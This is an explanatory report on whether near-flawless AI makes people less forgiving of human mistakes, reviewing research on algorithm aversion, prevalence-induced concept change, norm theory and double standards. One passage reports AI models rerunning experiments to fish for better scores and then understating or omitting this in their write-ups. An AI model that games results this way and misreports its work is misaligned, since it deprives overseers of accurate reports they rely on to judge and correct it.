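# How near-flawless AI changes people's tolerance for human error

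## What tolerance for human error is and how it is measured

Tolerance for human error is how many mistakes people will accept from someone, and how serious those mistakes can be, before they mark the work down, blame the person or replace them. Every workplace needs some of it, because competent people still misread figures and forget steps. Until recently, people judged those mistakes mainly against what other people would have done. AI systems now offer another comparison, because on some tasks they produce work in which users rarely see a mistake.

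An editor at a research institute reads two reports in one morning. An AI system drafted the first, and the editor finds nothing to correct. A colleague wrote the second, which has two slips: a percentage that doesn't match the table and an outdated name for a government agency. A few years ago the editor would have fixed both slips and forgotten them. Does reading the clean draft first make the editor think less of the colleague's report, or of the colleague? The same question arises in hospitals, courts and sport. It may matter most for people who check AI output for a living, because they will sometimes make wrong corrections.

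### The parts of tolerance

The editor's tolerance has three parts. The first is the threshold, which is how serious a slip must be before the editor counts it as a mistake. The second is the penalty, which is how far each mistake lowers the editor's opinion of the work or its author. The third is the editor's willingness to let the colleague continue, which shows in who gets the next assignment.

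What counts as a mistake, how heavily it is penalized, and what mark is needed to get more work can each change independently. Suppose an editor marks reports out of 100, ignores outdated agency names, takes off five points for a wrong percentage, and gives the author another assignment if the mark is 80 or higher. A colleague whose report has one wrong percentage and one outdated agency name scores 95 and gets another assignment. If the editor starts taking off five points for the agency name too, the mark falls to 90, and the colleague still gets another assignment. If the editor instead keeps ignoring the agency name but doubles the penalty for a wrong percentage, the mark also falls to 90. If the editor changes neither but raises the mark needed for another assignment to 96, the colleague still scores 95 but doesn't get one.

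A researcher who recorded only the mark of 90 could not tell a lower threshold from a heavier penalty, and one who recorded only who got the next assignment could miss both. To find the threshold, a researcher can show readers slips of varying seriousness and ask which ones need correcting. The penalty is the difference between the marks one group of readers gives a text with the slip and the marks another group gives the same text without it. To measure willingness to let someone carry on, a researcher needs to give people a choice, preferably one with money or other consequences attached.

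Two other changes are easy to confuse with a loss of tolerance. Running the colleague's report through an AI checker will reveal more mistakes, so the editor will give it a lower mark without being any stricter. The editor might also assign the next report to an AI system because it is cheaper. The colleague would have lost that assignment even with a spotless report, so the editor's tolerance for mistakes has not changed.

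A direct test of the question must also keep the human mistakes the same and vary only whether the participant has recently dealt with a machine that makes almost none. Very few studies do this. Most of the research cited on the subject measured how people treat the machine.

### Three terms for attitudes to machines

*Algorithm aversion* means avoiding an algorithm, typically after seeing it err, even when it does better than the human alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its experiments, participants chose whether a statistical model or a person would make the forecasts that set their bonus. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. The paper's example is a driver who shrugs off a bad detour of their own choosing but stops trusting the GPS after the same mistake.

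*Algorithm appreciation* is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when people believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured it by having people make an estimate, see some advice, and estimate again:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight on advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that an algorithm had produced it, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm was an average of those guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm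 label and 0.30 with the human one. At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a person. Aversion set in once participants saw the model make mistakes. Appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

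*Automation bias* means following a machine's output, or failing to act when it gives no alert, when one's own checking would have shown it to be wrong. The idea comes from studies in aviation and healthcare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, describe two explanations from that work. People assume automated systems are superior, and they are reluctant to make the effort of finding and weighing other information. Their own three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 citizens and then 1,345 civil servants, found no such bias. Participants facing contrary evidence were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The civil servants answered soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm at the tax authorities, which might have made them more cautious, but that can't explain the two earlier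 results. Survey participants also don't have other tasks competing for their attention, as pilots do, so the older findings may well hold in the settings where they arose.

The same population can show both aversion and automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most.

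These findings don't show how people judge the colleague with two slips. An editor who stops using an AI system after it invents a source, or who trusts the system too much, may still be either strict or lenient with colleagues. The experiments include people mainly as the alternative to the machine. Dietvorst and colleagues come closest, because they compare a machine's mistakes with a person's, but they set out to explain why people give up on the machine. Aversion, appreciation and automation bias are therefore at best clues to whether a machine that hardly errs makes people harder on one another.

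### How flawless the machines are

In this report, "near-flawless" describes a system that makes so few visible mistakes on a task that its users come to expect none, whatever its true error rate. Even the models of late 2026 fit this description much better on some tasks than on others.

The description "near-flawless" fits AI best where the task is narrow and the right answer is easy to check. The usual example is Hawk-Eye, the camera system that calls lines in tennis with errors of a few millimeters. Office work has fewer clear cases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's tasks and has partly automated basic chart-making. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) dropped that task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, now makes an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. No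 other task in the evaluation had reached even that modest level of reliability.

In breast cancer screening, by contrast, AI improves on radiologists' results, but screening still misses many cancers. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard screening or to screening in which software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists based on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the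 radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

These good results still leave about one cancer in five undetected at screening. Doctors diagnosed 82 of these missed cancers after AI-supported screening and 93 after standard screening, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI-supported figures are for radiologists and software working together, so they do not show the accuracy of the software alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading, in which two specialists examine the same images, found only 69.9 to 71.7% of cancers in the German screening program between 2011 and 2016. The program continued, so people were living with screening that missed more than a quarter of cancers.

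Another kind of error is work that reads well but is wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slowness, and Fable's brought no real improvement. The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate, but they conclude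 that a person would have to check all of the research carefully. Faults like these are hard to catch by reading because little in the write-ups was strictly untrue.

Honest confusion can look much the same in writing. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output-length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. The best systems met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found none that met the employee standard.

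Some experienced users nonetheless see few plain errors now. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes having Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick and other AI systems checked the result and found no major errors. The problems were of taste and judgment. The first version was accurate but dull, and the model wrote confident readings of poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. It identified neither problem until Mollick complained. This is one user's experience, and AI systems did part of the checking, but it suggests that a model can fall well short of an expert without making errors that are obvious to its user.

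### Why the visible mistakes may count for more

Readers can only react to the mistakes they see. Suppose the AI draft on the editor's desk contained a figure from the wrong year, and the editor missed it because the sentence read well. The editor would count two mistakes by the colleague and none by the AI. A fact-checker with the sources open would also count the AI's mistake, and it would be the worst of the three. If the AI draft affects how the editor treats the colleague, the effect will depend on the editor's count, because the editor never learns of the fact-checker's.

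Experiments on trust in machines support this, at least indirectly. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing a model make mistakes put people off it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Logg and colleagues found that people moved further toward the same advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an aid as highly competent affected how much people relied on it. In each case, people relied on the machine more or less than its accuracy justified. The claim that a machine's reputation also shapes how people treat a colleague is so far an inference.

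If that step is sound, a system that makes fairly frequent mistakes that are hard to notice could put more pressure on human colleagues than one that makes rare, obvious mistakes. Delay also hides mistakes. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss may not be discovered until months or years after the screening, so the radiologist sees what the software flags today but seldom what it missed. An expectation of perfection that rests on unnoticed mistakes should also be fragile, and one embarrassing failure might be enough to make the editor more forgiving of the colleague's two slips.

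There are three main positions on how near-flawless AI affects people's tolerance for one another's errors. The broadest is that standards rise generally, because people who get used to clean machine output come to expect it of everyone. Another is that people expect humans to err and hold them to a separate, gentler standard, which the machine's record barely affects. A narrower position is that standards rise only where a machine can check a human's work and show, case by case, that the human got it wrong.

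## The case that AI makes people less forgiving of human mistakes

Few researchers openly defend the broadest position, that standards rise generally. Florian Stoeckel comes close in the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. Stoeckel argues that once AI is a conceivable alternative, "people may start questioning whether human decision-making is always the best option," and describes AI as part of the "reference point" people have in mind. Stoeckel was discussing a survey experiment on hiring, in which people worried more about discrimination by human recruiters if they had first thought about AI recruiters.

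Most of the case rests on psychology that predates today's AI. It gives three reasons to expect an editor who has just read a clean AI draft to be harder on a colleague whose report has two small mistakes: the report looks worse next to cleaner work, small faults stand out more once large ones are rare, and a mistake seems less excusable when a tool could have prevented it.

### Comparison with cleaner work

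People seldom rate a thing entirely on its own. According to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, they compare it with roughly the average of what they have already encountered. A suitcase feels heavy to someone who has been lifting handbags. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published a year later, people instead judge an item by where it falls between the lowest and highest values they have seen and by how many of the other items rank below it.

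For example, suppose an office reviewer fails the worst fifth of the memos in each batch. In a batch of ten memos with 1 to 10 errors, one memo for each number, the memos with 9 and 10 errors fail. If the office adds ten error-free AI drafts to the batch, the worst fifth becomes four memos, so the ones with 7 and 8 errors fail too, even though they haven't changed.

This result depends largely on the reviewer's rule. A reviewer who failed every memo with nine or more errors would fail the same two memos whatever else was in the pile. The argument therefore holds only if people grade on a curve even when nobody has asked them to, and both theories imply that they do. In Helson's terms, the average falls from 5.5 errors to 2.75, so memos with 3, 4 and 5 errors go from better than average to worse than average.

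Range-frequency theory gives a more detailed prediction. Pollock, in *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, writes it as

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's distance from the lowest value, divided by the distance between the lowest and highest values. F is the share of the other items that rank below the item. The weight w sets how much R counts relative to F, and is about 0.5 in experiments.

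The memos are scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The memo with two errors starts with R = 1/9 and F = 1/9, so J is 0.11. Adding the AI drafts raises R to 2/10. It also raises F to 11/19, because eleven of the other nineteen memos now have fewer errors. J therefore rises to 0.39.

| Errors in the memo | Score among ten human memos | Score with ten clean AI drafts added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
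| 2 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the AI drafts arrived, a score of 0.39 would have fallen midway between the scores of the memos with four and five errors. If the theory applies to the editor, the colleague's memo with two errors is now judged as harshly as one with four or five used to be. The worst memo's score can't fall any further, while theScores of the cleanest human memos fall the most, so careful people would have more to fear from the comparison than careless ones.

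There is good evidence that people judge this way, though it comes from other tasks. Parducci's principles describe how people rate lifted weights, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. Researchers have tested the two theories against each other by changing how often items appear without changing the average. According to *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, a large body of this work shows that rank matters in many kinds of judgment. However, the colleague may still get the next assignment despite a lower rating.

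The arithmetic would be the same if an excellent colleague wrote ten clean memos. But an AI system can easily write half of what a department reads, which a single colleague rarely does.

### When mistakes become rare

Comparison changes how bad a known error looks, and a shortage of errors may also change what people count as an error. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, first tested this idea with colored dots. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the rest, that share began to fall after the 200th dot and reached 6% by the 351st. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' answers hardly changed.

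Students widened their idea of blue even when they knew that blue dots would become less common. So did students who were told to stay consistent, including those who could win $10 for doing so. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

The same thing happened with more complex material. In one task, 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. As the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, the students began to see threats in faces they would earlier have considered harmless. In another, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students began rejecting more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous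 proposal was to give volunteers a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually make them itch.

The ethics task is the closest of these to office work, because the students read documents and decided which could go ahead. An editor who used to find a wrong figure in every other report may now go days without seeing one. An outdated agency name that the editor used to ignore then starts to look like a mistake. The threshold for what counts as a mistake has dropped, even if the penalty for each one stays the same. The editor might not notice the change. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a problem can miss their own success, because they judge each new case against the better conditions they helped create.

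The effect of rarity may itself depend on comparison. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe later work in which Levari explained the effect with range-frequency theory. When Levari made blue dots rarer but also stretched the blue end of the scale, the in-between dots kept their relative position, and the widening of the category "blue" shrank or disappeared. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* also reports two experiments that reproduced the color effect, and the theory could predict its size and timing. If the same holds for documents, an occasional terrible AI draft might keep the editor tolerant, because an outdated agency name would look minor again next to an invented source.

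The most important limit on the effect is feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, ran the dot task online and analyzed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people called more of the in-between dots blue as blue became rare, as in the original study. When they learned after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer of them blue. Probably, people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and suspect they are missing some, while people with feedback see that most of their errors are false alarms and become more reluctant to say "blue". In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the feedback round first did not widen the category even after the feedback stopped.

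The effect is weaker in skilled work than in the dot experiments. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. As abnormal cells became rarer, both groups grew more reluctant to report one if they were getting feedback. Without feedback they showed little or none of that reluctance, but they didn't start seeing abnormal cells everywhere. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a similar result for road hazards. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude that the widening of the category is weaker and less consistent than the reluctance, and most robust where people have no clear standard to judge by.

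This matters for the editor because different faults come with different feedback. If a fact-checker later compares every percentage with its table, the editor learns which ones were wrong. With that feedback, the editor should miss more mistakes when they are rare. Overlooking a wrong percentage isn't tolerance, but the colleague still escapes criticism. No fact-checker can settle whether a paragraph was clear enough or an email professional enough, so the editor's standard can more easily become stricter. The rarity argument therefore explains fussiness about style better than strictness about facts.

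Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. In FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in an online list of studies that need replicating, Lukas Röseler wrote in March 2026 that the first dot experiment's results could be reproduced from the original data, but that a student under his supervision had failed to get the effect with new participants online. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, tested 201 women and failed to repeat a related finding that women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight. The researchers mostly blame a design that showed too few in-between bodies, and they don't treat their result as strong evidence against the effect. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, don't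 show the effect.

Lyu and colleagues replicated the color effect online, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. It is unclear whether the effect extends to a colleague's typing errors, because no one in these experiments judged a person's mistakes after seeing a machine's work.

### When a better outcome is easy to imagine

The colleague's wrong percentage may bother the editor for the simpler reason that the colleague had an AI checker that would have found the error in seconds.

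In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) explain why a thought like this can matter. They argue that people often decide how normal an event is only after it has happened, by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind. These can be memories of similar events or versions of the same event with a detail changed. In their words, "An abnormal event is one that has highly available alternatives." A bad outcome seems more surprising and provokes a stronger emotional response when a better one comes easily to mind.

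When the editor sees the wrong percentage and imagines the report with the right one, the simplest change to imagine is that the colleague used the checker. Because that is so easy to picture, the mistake looks less like bad luck and more like a lapse. This argument doesn't require the editor to have seen many clean drafts or used AI for weeks. The mistake itself can bring the tool to mind, so the effect could reach people who have only heard what such tools can do.

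A second theory explains how surprise at a mistake can lead to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarizes the path model of blame by Malle and colleagues, which links blame for unintended harm to a person's duty to prevent it and ability to do so. Widely available AI checkers make people more able to prevent slips. Once most colleagues use a checker, using one may come to feel like a duty.

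Medicine already has a version of this argument. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging view that doctors could be negligent if they fail to use a highly accurate AI tool that would have prevented an error. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more willing to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

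The psychology behind the argument has held up reasonably well. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) repeated three classic experiments with 684 people and again found that a bad outcome brings more regret when it follows unusual rather than routine behavior. However, this finding is about regret rather than the blame in the editor's question.

In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) measured blame for mistakes by autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. People blamed the human more if the machine had a manual mode, even when the human had no time to take over or lacked the ability. In those experiments the machine erred and a person might have prevented the mistake, whereas the editor's case is the reverse. If the effect also holds in reverse, colleagues could take the blame for not using a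 tool that would have missed the slip anyway. This is a real risk in breast screening, where AI-supported reading still misses cancers. A patient whose radiologist missed a tumor without the software may easily imagine that the software would have caught it.

The evidence from recent workplace experiments is less clear. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different*, asked people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee notices whether others in the office usually consult a senior analyst or an AI tool, then prepares a market analysis with help from one of the two. The client complains that the report lacks important insights. Participants reported how much they would regret their choice of helper.

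Participants regretted their choice more when it went against office custom, as norm theory predicts. An employee who asks a person when everybody else asks the AI can easily imagine having asked the AI too. But participants also regretted choosing the AI more, on average, than choosing the analyst. One wrote that with the analyst "I may have received better and more personalised guidance". Many participants, then, imagined a better outcome with the analyst. The extra regret about using AI was smaller where AI was the custom, which suggests that this comparison could shift as such tools become routine. However, the experiment measured people's regret about their own choices, and a manager might react differently to the same report.

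Two experiments tested how people judge others who work with AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if the human's teammate was an AI than if it was another person. Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, gave 341 business students a scenario in which a peer supplied work they depended on. When the work was poor, the students' opinion of the peer fell more if the peer had used AI, partly because they saw the peer as more responsible for the work's quality.

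Both results fit the prediction that AI leads people to punish human mistakes more harshly, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by making mistakes look avoidable. Magni and Tang's explanation is that people know AI invents things and expect anyone who uses it to check the output. If so, the peer is penalized because AI is known to be unreliable, and a near-flawless AI might even reduce the penalty. Stronger support would come from evidence that people punish a mistake more harshly because they believe a machine would have avoided it.

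### Whether human and machine work belong in one pile

The main objection is that people may not compare a colleague with a machine at all. Kahneman and Miller themselves say that the norm for a category should include only members of that category: "The norm for horses should not include carriages". If AI drafts and colleagues' reports are as different to the editor as carriages and horses, a flawless draft gives the editor no standard for judging a colleague's report.

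This would weaken all three arguments. A reviewer who put the ten AI drafts in a separate pile would fail only the memos with 9 and 10 errors, just as before. An editor who thought of colleagues' reports as a separate stream would find mistakes in them about as often as before, so mistakes would not have become rare. The imagined alternative might also change. Kahneman and Miller argue that when people picture how an event could have gone differently, they alter some features and hold others fixed. If the editor holds fixed that a person wrote and checked the report, the alternative that comes to mind is a more careful colleague rather than an AI checker.

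There is some evidence that people read work differently depending on who or what they think produced it. A study led by Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group gave the same error-filled document to more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals (described in Fortune, 2026). Some believed a human employee had written it, some an AI tool, and others a named AI "employee". Those who thought the AI employee had written it found fewer of the errors and were more likely to ask for another colleague to review it. They may have found fewer errors because they read less carefully, not because they were more lenient.

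But readers can only sort work by source if they know the source. A typical report may now start as an AI draft, which a colleague half rewrites before a second tool tidies the grammar. It reaches the editor with only the colleague's name on it. If enough people in the office work this way without mentioning it, the editor sees colleagues' reports getting cleaner and comes to expect fewer mistakes from people. A colleague who wrote unaided and made two slips then looks careless by comparison. Keeping a gentler standard for humans doesn't help, because the editor believes all the reports are human.

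This reply is strongest in offices, where many people handle the same text. It is weak where the machine's part is obvious, as with Hawk-Eye's line calls in tennis. Under this reply, the editor could also suspect that the software made the mistakes, though the students in Magni and Tang's study were harder on a peer who had used AI.

The two sides make different predictions, which an experiment could test. Readers could see the same error-free drafts, attributed to an AI system, to colleagues or to no one, and then grade a colleague's report that contains two small mistakes. If people judge all work against whatever they have just read, the grade should fall in every group. If they judge human and machine work by separate standards, the grade should fall among readers who think colleagues wrote the drafts but not among those who know an AI did.

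## The case that people keep a separate, gentler standard for humans

The argument for a separate standard is that people judge a person's work by what people usually manage and a machine's work by what a perfect machine would do, so better AI raises expectations only for AI. An editor who thinks of AI drafts and colleagues' reports as different kinds of work can be startled by a wrong percentage after a hundred clean AI drafts, yet calmly fix the same mistake in a colleague's report. Dietvorst and colleagues described this contrast when they wrote that "errors that we tolerate in humans become less tolerable when machines make them".

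This position holds that people expect machines to be perfect but don't expect more of other people just because a machine does better. Most of the evidence concerns only what people expect of machines.

### What people expect before anything goes wrong

Students in one American experiment expected a person to make more than three times as many mistakes as a machine (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). They made their predictions before looking at 200 slides of countryside around an army base, each for three-quarters of a second, and deciding whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Half expected help from a computer program and half from the previous participant's answers. Although the researchers warned everyone that the helper wasn't perfect, the students predicted an average of only 14 mistakes from the program, against 46 from the person.

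Suppose the program and the person each make 30 mistakes. That is 16 more than the students expected from the program and 16 fewer than they expected from the person, so the same record would disappoint them in the program and pleasantly surprise them in the person.

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they favored automated help over human help, yet they were more likely to neglect it when it would have improved their answers. The researchers explained the mismatch with a "perfect automation" schema, a mental picture of how machines perform. Psychologists usually divide this schema into high initial expectations and little forgiveness after a failure.

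The claim about people draws on the theory of shifting standards from social psychology. In the early 1990s, Monica Biernat and colleagues proposed that people judge members of a group by what they expect of that group. Someone who calls a woman tall usually means tall for a woman, and might call a man of the same height average. The meaning of words like "tall", "good" and "careless" depends on the group being judged, unlike that of feet and inches. The editor may likewise call a colleague's report good and mean good for a person. Biernat's theory is about human groups such as men and women, so extending it to machines is an inference, though a natural one.

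The theory also suggests that a gentler standard protects people less than it seems to. Biernat and Theresa Vescio asked students to act as managers of a mixed softball team. The students praised women more than men for getting a hit, because they had expected less of them, but they also left more women on the bench. An editor could likewise be kind about a colleague's two slips but give the next assignment to the AI system.

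### How people react when they see a mistake

An experiment from about ten years ago is one of the clearest demonstrations of the double standard. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol of the University of Wisconsin asked 160 undergraduates to make forecasts for scheduling hospital rooms, a task unfamiliar to all of them, Quartz reported. Some got advice from an "advanced computer system" and others from a human specialist in operating-room management. The two groups trusted their advisers equally at first. Halfway through the 14 rounds, both advisers gave bad advice. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70% to under 45%, while use of the specialist's fell by only about 5%.

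The students said they had more in common with the human adviser, which may be part of the reason. But the human was also an expert in the field, and people may forgive an expert for reasons that don't apply to an ordinary colleague.

The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues were larger and put money at stake. In three of the five, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, using details from their applications. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Before choosing which forecasts would determine their bonus, some participants saw a statistical model make 10 or 15 forecasts, some saw a human's forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it, but seeing the human's errors did not significantly change how often people chose the human, even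 though those errors were larger. Of the 741 people who saw both, 610 saw the model do better.

In most of these experiments, however, "the human" was the participant, and people are generous to themselves. Only one experiment, with 354 participants, offered a choice between the model and a stranger. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.86 among those who had watched the model. Confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.79 among those who had watched the stranger. Both drops were statistically significant and fairly similar in size. When participants watched their own forecasts instead, their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly. Some of the leniency in these results is therefore leniency toward oneself, which would not extend to a colleague.

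The same experiments come close to testing whether a machine's record raises the standard for people. Some participants saw only the human's forecasts, while others also saw those of a more accurate model. If the model's record raised the standard, those who saw both should have had less confidence in the human.

| Whose forecasts, and of what | How much larger the human's errors were | Confidence in the human, seen alone | Confidence in the human, seen beside the model |
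|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own, students | 15% | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| The participant's own, airline passengers | 97% | 2.90 | 3.03 |
| The participant's own, airline passengers (repeat) | 90% | 2.78 | 2.90 |
| A stranger's, students | 15% | 2.79 | 2.97 |

Confidence in the human was slightly higher beside the model in all four cases, though chance could explain each difference. This held even in the airline task, where the human's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. This result is better evidence that people keep a separate standard for humans than the better-known finding that people abandon algorithms.

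It has two weaknesses. The model was far from flawless, missing a student's true ranking by an average of 23 percentile points. Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which is open to the problem Biernat's theory describes. Those who had seen the model may have meant "fairly confident, for a person" and given the same number as before.

### The error rates people say they accept

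On the first day a Danish hospital department used an AI system that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, the system got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year preparing, and its members were surprised at how skeptical one mistake made them. In February 2022, they polled colleagues at a morning conference about acceptable error rates. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 staff members, from radiologists to secretaries, would on average accept mistakes in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. The researchers left out a 45th, who would have accepted mistakes from AI in 80% of cases. Including that answer would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

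The error rate the staff would accept from humans is close to the rate at which humans actually err. Earlier research found that people reading knee X-rays for arthritis disagreed with experts in 10 to 14% of cases. The software's error rate in testing was 13%, about the same as a person's but twice what the staff would accept from it. Lenskjold and colleagues, who call the AI "the asocial guy in the room," suggest that human colleagues have built up goodwill that it lacks.

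The poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first, but the answers fit the idea that people judge humans by what humans usually do. The gentler standard could then tighten even if no one compares people with machines. If AI helps radiologists make fewer mistakes, the usual human error rate falls, and the rate that colleagues find acceptable may fall with it.

Other surveys cast doubt on the idea that people measure machines against perfection. German surgeons surveyed in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* set a high standard for AI, but they based it on human specialists. About 65% wanted AI that screens for disease to match or beat specialists with at least ten years' experience, including 18% who wanted it to beat those with more than 15 years. They set a still higher standard for AI that supports treatment decisions.

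British patients had no clear preference between a human and an AI as the first reader of their scans. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of an eye charity's newsletter to rank 13 versions of a scan-reading service. The versions differed in whether a person or an AI read the scan first, how often the reading was wrong (5, 10 or 20% of the time), how fast the result came, and who, if anyone, checked it. Among the 181 who finished, the error rate and the presence of a checker each accounted for about a third of the preferences, while whether the first reader was human or AI accounted for only 11%.

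This study is weak evidence against a double standard because its method could hardly have found one. If patients keep a separate standard, a 10% error rate should count more heavily against an AI than against a person. The analysis couldn't show whether it did, because it assumed that each feature of the service mattered independently of the others. The study does show that these patients had no general objection to AI, though about half of those who started the survey didn't finish it, so the most persistent or interested respondents may have shaped the result.

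### What newer experiments have found

Most of the evidence that people treat machines more harshly comes from a time when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. Participants reacted to a formula or to a computer they had only read about. More recent results vary much more, and several contradict the idea that people give up on a machine after one mistake.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, separated the effect of being human from the effect of being an expert, which the hospital-scheduling experiment had not done. Participants in a simulated X-ray task had help from what they believed was an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The helper performed perfectly, then made mistakes, then performed perfectly again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust fell after the mistakes and then recovered,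 and forgiveness did not differ between the three. If that pattern holds generally, the specialist in the Wisconsin experiment may have kept the students' trust because of expertise rather than because of being human.

The kind of mistake may matter more than who makes it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise can recognize. People were more put off an algorithm by these errors than by equally large ones that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, one with a numerical estimate and one with a reasoning problem, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one.

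If people punish blatant mistakes equally in humans and machines, the editor's colleague could still end up with a worse reputation than the AI. The colleague's mistake, a percentage that doesn't match its table, is blatant, while the errors in a fluent AI draft tend to take work to find.

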